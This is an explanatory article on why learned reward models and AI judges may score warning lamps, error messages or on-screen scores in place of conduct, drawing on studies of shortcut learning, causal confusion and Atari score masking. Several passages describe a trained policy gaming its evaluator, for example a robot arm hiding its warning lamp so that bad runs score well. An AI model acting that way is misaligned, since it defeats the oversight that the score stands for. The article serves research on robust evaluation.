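# How warnings and penalty displays become reward features in learned evaluators

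## What does it mean for a warning to become a reward feature?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model trained or prompted to score behaviour. Research groups and companies use these models to grade robots, game-playing programs, chatbots and software agents, because human graders cannot watch everything these systems do. The evaluator's input, such as camera frames, screenshots or text, often includes signs that something has gone wrong, such as a warning lamp, an error message or a counter of remaining lives. An evaluator that learns from examples may come to score the sign instead of the behaviour, and may even score the sign as good.

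The Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed research arm, has status lights on both sides of its base. According to Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2025), solid red marks a severe error, and slowly flashing red marks a safety violation or an application error. Suppose that a camera films the arm and its base, people mark short clips as good or bad, and a model learns from their marks to score new clips. The clips in which the arm strikes the table are mostly the ones with a red light, so the model can reproduce the marks by tracking either the arm or the light. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has reported this failure on this arm, but its parts are common. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour, and their data sources include RoboArena, a project in which people compare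 runs on Franka arms without knowing which system produced them.

The policy is the system being judged, which chooses the actions. Its conduct is what it did. The observation is everything the evaluator receives as input, whether pixels, text or both. A label is the human or automatic judgement that the evaluator learns to reproduce. An indicator is a visible sign that something is wrong. In this case, the blow to the table is conduct, the clip is the observation, the mark "bad" is the label and the red lamp is an indicator.

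### From comparisons to a reward

When engineers use an evaluator's score to train another system, the evaluator is a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that much later work follows. The researchers showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which one showed better things happening. People could also call a tie or decline to judge. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and the researchers collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

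To turn choices into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still gives as the basis of the standard reward model. If r(A) is the model's total score for clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

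The formula also shows how a lamp can become a reward feature, meaning a property of the observation that changes the score. If clips with the lamp off beat clips with the lamp on nine times out of ten, a model whose score depended only on the lamp would fit those choices best by scoring lamp-off clips about 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of nine). The lamp would then predict nine choices in ten correctly. Because the recorded choices do not include reasons, the fit would be the same whether people disliked the collision or the light.

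The policy then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It acts, the reward model scores the result, and an algorithm changes the policy so that the predicted score rises. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than one per cent of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward model supplied the rest of the feedback, which makes the method appealing but also lets a mistake in the reward model spread.

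In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such a mistake spreads. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but runs in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and the share of wrong-drawer runs hardly changed. Their explanation is that training makes an outcome more common when its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Their scenes contained no warning displays, but if the same rule applies to a warning lamp, a policy will drift towards hiding the lamp wherever doing so makes a bad run score higher than other bad runs.

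Many evaluators only give verdicts and are not used for training. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 vision-language models, which process both images and text, as judges of software agents using a computer. Each judge received the last five states of a session, along with the agent's actions and written reasoning, and answered success or failure. Such a judge has not been fitted to clips of the task with a Bradley–Terry formula, but it too must judge from the observation alone.

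### Label, penalty number, visible sign

Disapproval can reach a learner as a label, a number or part of the scene, and the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues include all three. The researchers gave people comparing clips of the game BeamRider written instructions that described getting shot as "very bad", and this disapproval reached the reward model only through the people's choices. In other runs, a program took the place of the human judges, and in every game but Pong the researchers replaced the end of an episode with a penalty subtracted from the reward. Atari games also show the score on the screen, and the researchers blacked out that area in all seven games because a model could use it to "trivially infer the reward".

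A warning here means a visible sign, such as a red lamp. The lamp appears in the images during training and in every image the evaluator scores later, and the arm the policy controls can reach it. People attach labels to clips during training, but the reward model has to score later clips without them. A penalty is a number in the training program, not part of the image. One event can affect the reward model in several ways at once. For example, a red lamp may prompt a person to label a clip as bad and also remain visible in the clip, where the model can detect it.

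### Substitution and sign reversal

In substitution, the evaluator scores the warning indicator instead of the conduct, though it correctly treats a warning as bad and its absence as good. A landlord makes this mistake by judging how carefully a tenant cooks by whether the smoke alarm has gone off, because a tenant who removes the battery will be rated as careful.

In sign reversal, the evaluator gives a higher score when the indicator of failure or danger is present. For example, a teacher who corrects only finished work leaves no red ink on the blank pages of an exercise book. A parent who notices this might conclude that more red ink means a better pupil, and would then count the marks that record errors in the pupil's favor.

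A toy formula distinguishes complete substitution from sign reversal. Let the score be a × (quality of conduct) + b × (lamp), where the lamp is 1 when lit and 0 when dark. In complete substitution, a is close to zero and b is negative, while in sign reversal b is positive, whatever the size of a. Real evaluators are seldom this simple, and partial substitution, in which both terms affect the score, is more likely.

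Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, come close to measuring b directly. They took clips of a robot making progress that an AI judge had assessed correctly both as filmed and in reverse order. Without changing the frames, they added a line of text, presented as the robot's log, saying that the robot was "losing ground". Compared with a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames, this false warning turned correct verdicts into failures more often by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 38 points for Qwen3.7 Flash and 56.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. The robot's conduct was identical in each comparison, so the difference in verdicts came from the text. This is good evidence of partial substitution in prompted judges. It is weaker evidence about a reward model trained on clips with a lamp in the corner, because the indicator here was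 a written sentence that stated the answer outright.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a paper on judging computer tasks, describes a smaller case in which a judge had to decide whether a video player was in fullscreen mode. The judge took the visible playback controls as proof of failure and never checked the size of the window. Here too, the judge relied on a display instead of checking the fact itself, although playback controls are not a warning.

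The nearest analogue to sign reversal in this early work comes from a simulated reaching task with no display. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted rewards to comparisons of a simulated arm reaching for a target. One learned reward increased with the difference between hand and target along one axis, when it should have decreased. An accuracy test can evidently miss a wrong sign on one feature, since learned rewards for this task agreed with about 97 per cent of held-out comparisons. Yet the policy trained on them reached the target in 10 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward.

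Two related failures differ from these. In the first, the policy itself responds to a display. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car trained by imitation that brakes only when its dashboard brake light is on, and a policy that follows a visible payoff fails in the same way. The fault is in how the policy chooses actions, and the evaluator may be sound. In the second, the evaluator overlooks a warning. *OSReward* measures the share of failed sessions that a judge catches, and a low share means that the judge is too lenient. A judge that passes a session despite a visible error message gives the message too little weight, whereas substitution gives it too much. Covering the message would therefore help against substitution but make the lenient judge worse.

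### When a warning is good evidence

It is reasonable for a person to suspect trouble on seeing a red lamp, and for an evaluator to lower its score. But the evaluator can go wrong by relying on what statisticians call a spurious feature, a part of the observation that goes with the label in training but is not the reason for it. By that definition even a dependable alarm is usually spurious, because people mark the clip down for the collision and not for the light. The lamp would be part of the reason if the task were to finish without setting off any alarm. Spurious correlations can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable enough to be useful. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of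 image classifiers, likewise treats spurious features as "not always harmful". It considers them harmful when the feature alone is enough to trigger the prediction without the real object.

An indicator is legitimate evidence rather than a harmful spurious feature if its link to conduct will hold where the evaluator is going to work. The Franka lamp shows how a real link can weaken. According to its manual, solid yellow can mean either a warning or the ordinary locking or unlocking of the brakes, and the light may also turn yellow during sensor calibration when nothing is wrong. Solid red also appears when the controller loses communication, which may be unrelated to how well the arm was handling the cup. Franka Robotics cautions that the lights "are not certified safety functions". Zhao and Yang describe the opposite problem, in which a status line that software infers from the controller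 can report success after the object has slipped from the gripper.

The link between a warning and bad conduct is most likely to fail when the policy can change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 clips are bad, and that the warning lamp is lit in 45 of the bad clips and 5 of the good ones. Of the 50 clips with no lit lamp in view, only 5 are bad, so not seeing a lit lamp is fair evidence of good conduct. If the policy then learns to hide the lamp behind its forearm in 36 of the 45 bad clips where it is lit, 86 clips have no lit lamp in view, and 41 of them are bad. The share of bad clips among those that look safe rises from 10 to 48 per cent, although the arm strikes the table as often as before.

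Research on strategic classification, which studies classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, distinguishes improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls a subject's response improvement when it changes the real outcome for the better, and gaming when it changes only the prediction. An arm improves if it stops striking the table, but games the evaluator if it shields the lamp. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that classifiers built on spurious correlations risk being gamed, while a classifier built on causes can become more accurate as its subjects adapt. Much of this theory concerns people, who weigh the effort each change takes, but the argument requires only that the subject adapts to the score, which reinforcement learning guarantees.

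One response is to require that a reward ignore non-causal features entirely. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes this for language models, where such features include the length or style of an answer. Little is lost by ignoring length, because a longer answer is not in itself a better one. But a reward that ignores an alarm can fail to penalize a collision. If the collision happens behind the arm, out of the camera's view, the lamp is the only sign of it in the observation.

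### A phenomenon without a settled name

There is no standard term for an evaluator that scores a warning display, and "substitution" and "sign reversal" are not established terms for it. Relevant findings appear under several broader terms. Tien and colleagues use "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that passes its accuracy test but still produces poor behaviour. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives "shortcut learning" as another name for reliance on spurious features. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the same problem, is named after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Work on reward hacking also overlaps with this topic, though it focuses on what the policy does with a flawed score.

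Few studies test warnings directly, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases. For trained reward models, the closest case is the score display in video games. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) found that a reward model for the submarine game Seaquest depended most consistently on the printed score. This shows that a reward model can come to depend on a display, but not how it would treat a warning, since a score counts successes and a warning marks failures. Studies of medical images with clinicians' marks, and of texts that contain refusals, help show what happens when the material already includes someone's verdict. Experiments on AI judges of screenshots and logs use real messages about errors and progress, but mostly with judges that weren't trained on the task. Robotics researchers have hardly studied the question, though the warning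 lamp would matter most in their field. The new benchmark by Liang and colleagues separates the task from four things that usually accompany it, using cases of motion without effect, a wrong destination or other broken constraint, an achievement later lost, and a missing camera view, but it has no test in which only a warning changes.

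## Why would an evaluator learn the warning instead of the behaviour?

When the Franka arm strikes the table, the controller turns the lamp red, and a person watching the clip marks it as bad. The red lamp and the bad mark are correlated because the strike causes both. Statisticians call a shared cause like this a confounder.

In each training step, the model scores a batch of clips, and the training program compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment tends to strengthen the features that predicted the labels in that batch. The lamp predicted them, so its weight grows, regardless of why the lamp matched the labels.

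Conduct causes the warning lamp to light, which sets warnings apart from the spurious features that most reward-model research considers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives a causal graph for language models in which causal and non-causal factors each have an arrow to the predicted reward, and no arrow joins the two groups. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) goes further and assumes in its analysis that no spurious attribute is a direct or indirect effect of a causal one. That may be reasonable for the formatting of a chatbot's answer, but a lamp that lights up because the arm hit the table breaks the assumption, so the analysis does not cover it.

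### An alarm that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose, in a made-up example, that an alarm agrees with the label in 95 per cent of clips, and that a model can recognise bad conduct from the rest of the image with 75 per cent accuracy. Half the clips are bad. Each source errs equally often on good and bad clips, and the two sources' errors are independent.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add up. The alarm multiplies or divides the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the image reading by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The best possible combination is therefore

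log-odds of bad conduct = ± ln 19 ± ln 3 = ± 2.94 ± 1.10

with a plus where the source points to bad conduct and a minus where it points to good. In a set of 160 clips, 80 of them bad, the four combinations come out as follows.

| Image reading | Alarm | Clips | Of these, bad | Chance of bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | on | 58 | 57 | 98% |
| good | on | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| bad | silent | 22 | 3 | 14% |
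| good | silent | 58 | 1 | 2% |

When the image points to bad conduct but the alarm is silent, the odds of bad conduct are 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14 per cent. This is correct for these clips, because in 19 of the 22 the conduct was fine and the image reading was wrong. The image doesn't overturn the alarm in any row, so the model's verdicts are the same as if it had ignored the image, and they are right in 152 of the 160 clips.

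If the bulb burns out, or the policy learns to cover the lamp, every clip falls into one of the two bottom rows. There, the model estimates only a 14 per cent chance of bad conduct even when the image clearly shows a collision, so it passes every clip. Its accuracy drops from 95 per cent to 50, while a model that used only the image would still be 75 per cent accurate.

The 75 per cent figure measures how accurately the model reads the arm, not a property of the conduct itself. A model that could read the arm with 99 per cent accuracy would give the image a weight of ln 99, or 4.60, which would outweigh the alarm. But the alarm also weakens the training pressure to read the arm better. The usual training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 per clip. For a model without an alarm, learning to read the image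 at 75 per cent accuracy cuts the loss by 0.131. For a model that already uses the alarm, the same skill cuts it by 0.026, about a fifth as much.

The assumption that the errors are unrelated is optimistic, because the camera and the alarm may both miss a light touch on the table. In that case, a silent alarm and a clean-looking image are weaker evidence of good conduct than the bottom row suggests.

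### Why held-out clips do not reveal it

Developers normally check an evaluator on clips kept out of training. If those clips come from the same recordings, the alarm agrees with 95 per cent of their labels too, so a model that follows the alarm scores 95 per cent and passes. Only the 8 clips in 160 where the alarm and label disagree could reveal the problem. The model gets all 8 wrong, but this is easy to miss in the average score. If the alarm always agreed with the label, there would be no such clips, and no test on those recordings could show whether the model had learned the alarm or the behaviour.

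Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general requirement that every combination of the underlying factors must have some chance of appearing in the data. They tested what happens as that condition weakens, using chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, generated preferences from it, and varied how closely the two qualities were correlated in training. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on new examples from the same source, and from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on examples where the correlation was negative. A developer who tested only on examples from the same source would have missed most of the loss in accuracy. However, both qualities counted towards the true reward, so the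 result supports the point about testing but does not show how heavily an evaluator would rely on a warning.

In their other experiment, the person's aim is a common cause of the prompt and the label. People who want to probe a chatbot for harmful behaviour write different prompts from people who want help, and they also prefer different answers. When aim and prompt type matched perfectly in training, all three reward-model designs they tested scored just below 55 per cent on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50.

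### The brake light and the previous action

The fullest account of this mechanism concerns policies. De Haan and colleagues introduce their causal graph with a thought experiment about a car that brakes only when its brake light is on. One driving model receives an image of the dashboard and the view through the windscreen. An identical model receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings of a human driver well, but only the model with the masked dashboard drives properly on the road.

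In the graph, the observation at time t consists of several factors. The expert's action at time t depends on some of them, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action influence every factor in the present observation, and they are the confounder. For example, a pedestrian stepped out a moment ago and the driver braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking, and the light now predicts the braking without having caused it.

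A policy that copies the recordings learns how often the driver brakes when the light happens to be on. A safe policy needs to know how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand, which causal theory writes as p(action | do(light on)). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Selecting the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also selects certain seasons, with their usual rainfall, whereas turning the sprinkler on for ten minutes doesn't change the season. Likewise, switching on the brake light wouldn't change the driver's braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gives the right answer for every such intervention must have found the correct causal graph.

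They also found that they could not recover that graph from recordings alone. In MountainCar, a simple control task where a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, they measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's next action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654, more than the first cause. Once they took the previous state and action into account, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine the present state. A standard algorithm for finding causes in passive data would have classified none of the three as a cause.

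The researchers gave some policies a display of the previous action. In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they added the action to the numbers the policy received. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they printed it on the screen as a small symbol. Comparison policies received random noise in place of the added action, or the unaltered game image. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run, the policies with the display needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the display had the lower validation loss but earned less reward when it played.

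De Haan and colleagues also cite a result from earlier work on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where only one of two policies received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only a little over half as far. Overfitting to the training recordings probably doesn't explain this, because that policy also did better on held-out recordings. The distances are firmer evidence than the collision counts, which vary widely (the reported spread for the policy with history is 5.72). A car's recent path also contains much besides the last action, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with the Atari symbol.

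### From policies to evaluators

The argument also applies to evaluators, because a reward model or success classifier learns from recordings in which a shared cause ties an irrelevant sign to the right answer. The warning lamp corresponds to the brake light, the label to the expert's action, and the conduct being judged to the past, which was the shared cause in the driving case. The amount of damage differs, because a driving policy affects its own next observation: if it fails to brake, the light stays off, which makes it less likely to brake a moment later. An evaluator that only gives verdicts has no such loop, so a mistake on one clip does not affect the next. Training a policy on the evaluator's scores brings the loop back, but it then runs through the policy's learning rather than through a single drive.

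Unlike the expert's braking, the label may depend on the lamp, because the rater might be looking at it. To test this, somebody could edit a lit lamp into a clip of faultless work and ask for a new label. If the label changed, the lamp would be one of its causes, and a model that used the lamp would be copying its human teachers faithfully. A rater may also know things the recording doesn't show, for instance from having stood beside the arm. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study the corresponding problem for policies and distinguish hidden causes that the expert can observe from those that nobody can.

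In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in reward models. They trained Bradley–Terry models on pairs of simulated runs in which a robot arm handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The label always favoured the larger cube, which was always the same colour within each task. The researchers then swapped the colours. For models trained on camera images, accuracy in the pulling task fell from 100 per cent on held-out pairs with the familiar colours to 5.3 per cent on the swapped pairs. In the picking task, it fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the pulling model was choosing by colour in nearly every pair.

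Models that received the state of the scene as numbers instead of pictures lost less in every task. In pulling, they fell from 100 to 86.7 per cent. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, a standard model trained on two tasks together improved only marginally. Cube colour is not a warning. The cube's size did not cause its colour, and the colour always matched the label in training, which an alarm seldom does. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model fitted in the usual way can mistake a conspicuous sign for the property that decided the labels, and that testing on held-out pairs does not reveal the mistake.

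### Why networks prefer what is easy to detect

The worked example uses the log-odds weights of an ideal statistician, but real networks can rely even more heavily on an easy feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They trained networks on artificial datasets in which they controlled both, and compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, since some reliance on a correlated feature is correct. In one setting, the real feature was right 90 per cent of the time, while the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias was larger in deeper networks and close to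 zero in purely linear models.

A warning lamp is easy for a network to learn largely because it stays in one place. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, reports evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. If you averaged all the bad clips of the arm into one picture and all the good clips into another, the two would differ clearly at the lamp. Collisions happen in different places and at different times, so they would blur into the background. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks simply favour patterns that occur often, in which case they would still favour the lamp.

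The evidence suggests that a screen that flashes red is more likely to become a shortcut than a small lamp or an icon a few pixels wide. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and it favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the raw data. In its test on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time, colour accounted for about a quarter of that variation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures rely on a few coarse components of the image even though the fine detail predicts the label better. But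 earlier work that Hermann and colleagues cite found classifiers relying on individual telltale pixels, so small features can also become shortcuts.

An evaluator that learns the warning first may never go on to learn the behaviour. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which networks learned only one of two useful features. Each training image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to their output. Neither larger networks nor several common safeguards changed this.

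LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this can happen in a small network. The correct label in their model depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. Similarly, whether a gripper strikes a table depends on where it is relative to the table. A third input agrees with the label most of the time, as a lamp would. The network's weight on this third input grows exponentially from the start, and soon the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. Confident correct answers lead to almost no correction, so the network has little left to learn the real rule from. It ends up right on nearly all the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all the others.

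The proof requires the share of exceptions to the shortcut to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation. In a simulated run with 100 inputs and 10 per cent exceptions, the shortcut still suppressed the real rule. With a larger share of exceptions, the network learned the rule but also kept the shortcut, in a separate group of its units. In the simplified calculation, a network that has learned only the shortcut settles at a confidence of ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. For an alarm that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, this is ln 19, the same weight the ideal statistician gave it.

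An evaluator is therefore more likely to learn a warning that tracks the behaviour more reliably. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. The measure failed to detect another shortcut that the network learned later, which matters when a scene contains several signs of trouble, such as a lamp and a text message. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced shortcut learning through the layers of image classifiers. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the late layers by losing information about the real feature.

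Whether more training data would help depends on what the labels reward. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of relying on a feature is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a model that reads the feature, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that its wrong or uncertain predictions cost. A lamp has a low L. If reading conduct takes 2,000 bits more but saves 0.1 bits per clip, to use invented figures, then the lamp is the cheaper choice up to 20,000 clips and conduct is cheaper after that. The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and with small watermarks at the edge of the image. Across their settings, the amounts of data at which networks changed from one feature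 to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts.

More data can also move networks from the right feature to the wrong one. When the watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when they had more. An alarm that is right 95 per cent of the time is in the same position as the watermark if judging from the image can't get past 75 per cent. So is any lamp that the raters themselves rely on. Marty and colleagues predict that using more watermark patterns delays the switch, because the model has more to memorise. A lamp that always looks the same is about the easiest sign to learn. Error messages come in many wordings and should be harder to learn, unless the evaluator starts from a model that can already read.

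## What happens when scores and lives counters stay visible to a reward model?

Video games are convenient for finding substitution because the screen shows the player's successes and failures while the game's program records the true reward. The score is a reward display that rises when the player does something right, and the lives counter is a penalty display that drops when the player dies. Researchers have tested how a visible score affects a reward model, but nobody appears to have published the same test for a lives counter.

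### The score in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues trained reward models for two Atari games. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine and shoots fish and enemy submarines, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The researchers recorded an expert policy playing each game and fitted a model directly to the game's true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Because the training used no human judgements, these models should be more accurate than models fitted to people's noisy preferences. Each model received the four latest frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale.

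The researchers blurred one small region of the picture at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The prediction depended most on the ball's position in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest.

Breakout and Seaquest both display a score, but they update it at different times. Seaquest updates its score in the same frame the player earns the reward, so a model that sees several successive frames can detect a point from a change in the score's pixels, without recognising any digits. Breakout updates its score one step later. The screen still shows the old score when the model has to predict the reward, so the model has to predict it from the ball and the bricks.

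Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and reran the same models. The Breakout model still gave 0 or 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier. This second test matters because heat maps alone can mislead. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing systems based on such maps and found that only three had further experimental support. When the researchers altered the displayed score in Amidar, the policy's play got worse to differing degrees while the maps stayed much the same.

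A short delay would probably not protect a reward model trained on human preferences. The Breakout model had to predict the reward at every step, whereas Christiano and colleagues compared Atari clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and only the total for each clip counted. If a point is equally likely to fall on any step of the clip, a display that lags by d steps still changes within the same clip in a share

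(25 − d) / 25

of cases. That is 96 per cent for a lag of one step and 60 per cent for a lag of ten, or two-thirds of a second. A model trained on such clips could therefore have used the Breakout score as well. By the same reasoning, a warning lamp that comes on within half a second of a collision would be lit in most of the clips that show one.

### Did the policies suffer?

Michaud and colleagues also trained policies for 10 million steps, some on the true reward and others on rewards learned by models trained with the score visible. The last column below is the learned-reward return as a share of the true-reward return.

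| Game | Score on screen | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |

Even without its most important feature, the Seaquest model trained a policy that did better than random play, so a large change in an evaluator's output does not necessarily ruin the policy.

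When the score was removed, the return under the true reward fell by 47 per cent, so the rise from 41 to 58 per cent does not mean that removing it helped. The true reward comes from the game's program and cannot depend on the picture. However, the policies received the same altered screen and may have been using the score themselves. The difference may also be chance, since the results include no measure of spread between runs.

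Breakout is a useful control because its reward model did not depend on the score. Yet the policy trained on that model lost 37 per cent of its return when the score disappeared, while the corresponding Seaquest policy lost only 24 per cent. These figures therefore cannot isolate the harm done by relying on the display. With the score shown, the two learned rewards did about equally well against their baselines, which is consistent with substitution doing little damage while the display remains accurate.

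A policy can survive a distorted reward because reinforcement learning depends on which behaviour earns more, and many changes leave that order alone. Doubling every reward has no effect on the best policy. Neither does replacing the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Added up over a game, the extra terms cancel except at the very beginning and end. On the other hand, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the evaluator's output and still send the policy to the wrong place.

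### A reward for the goal's disappearance

In a simpler experiment, Michaud and colleagues worked out the exact rule a reward model had learned. A policy moved a block around an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 for anything else. The reward model received pictures from before and after each move. Calculating the true reward requires both pictures, because the earlier one shows where the goal is and the later one shows whether the moving block now covers it.

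The learned reward was sensitive almost entirely to the later picture. The researchers guessed that the model had learned a shorter rule, which was to give 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. In training this rule always gave the right answer, because the goal disappeared from view only when the policy reached it. They then made test pictures by hand:

- With no goal anywhere on the grid, the model gave nearly 1, where the true reward was 0.
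- With two goals and the moving block on one of them, it gave nearly 0, where the true reward was 1.
- With many goals on the grid, it gave a large negative number.

Next they used the same model in a version of the game with a goal in each corner. It now gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Those values are wrong, but reaching a goal still got the highest reward, and a policy trained on them did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward.

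Michaud and colleagues describe, but did not test, a change that would end this luck. If the grid held an object that deleted every goal block on contact, a policy trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward. A goal block is not a warning, but the learned rule has the same form as substitution on a warning lamp, since both give a high score whenever a certain thing is out of sight. Deleting the goal blocks would raise the learned reward in the same way that covering the lamp with a forearm raises the robot's score.

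### What researchers cover up

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from Atari games before testing any method of learning rewards. Several groups were already doing so. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) blacked out the score, as Christiano and colleagues had done.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) went further by masking the score and the number of lives in every game. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward model to comparisons between excerpts from about a dozen recorded games ranked from worst to best. They worried that, with the score visible, the network would learn only to recognise something like the number of digits in it. Unlike the shortcut in Seaquest, which uses the moment the score changes,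 this one would use the size of the total.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues, besides the score | Brown and colleagues, besides the score and lives |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | count of enemy ships | sector number, count of enemy ships |
| Enduro | speedometer | bottom half of the dashboard, including race position |
| Seaquest | nothing more | oxygen meter, number of divers found |
| Hero | game not used | power level, inventory |

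These experienced researchers covered the displays because they expected trouble, but none of the groups compared covered with uncovered displays, so their work doesn't show how much trouble there would have been.

In Enduro, a racing game, Brown and colleagues' mask left the odometer visible. They made heat maps by covering small patches of the screen and found that the reward model was still partly sensitive to the odometer. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) applied the same masks in a follow-up method, and its reward model was sensitive to the speedometer in the Enduro frame it scored lowest. Neither result implies a bad policy. The T-REX policy for Enduro averaged 587 points, while the best recording it had learned from scored 84.

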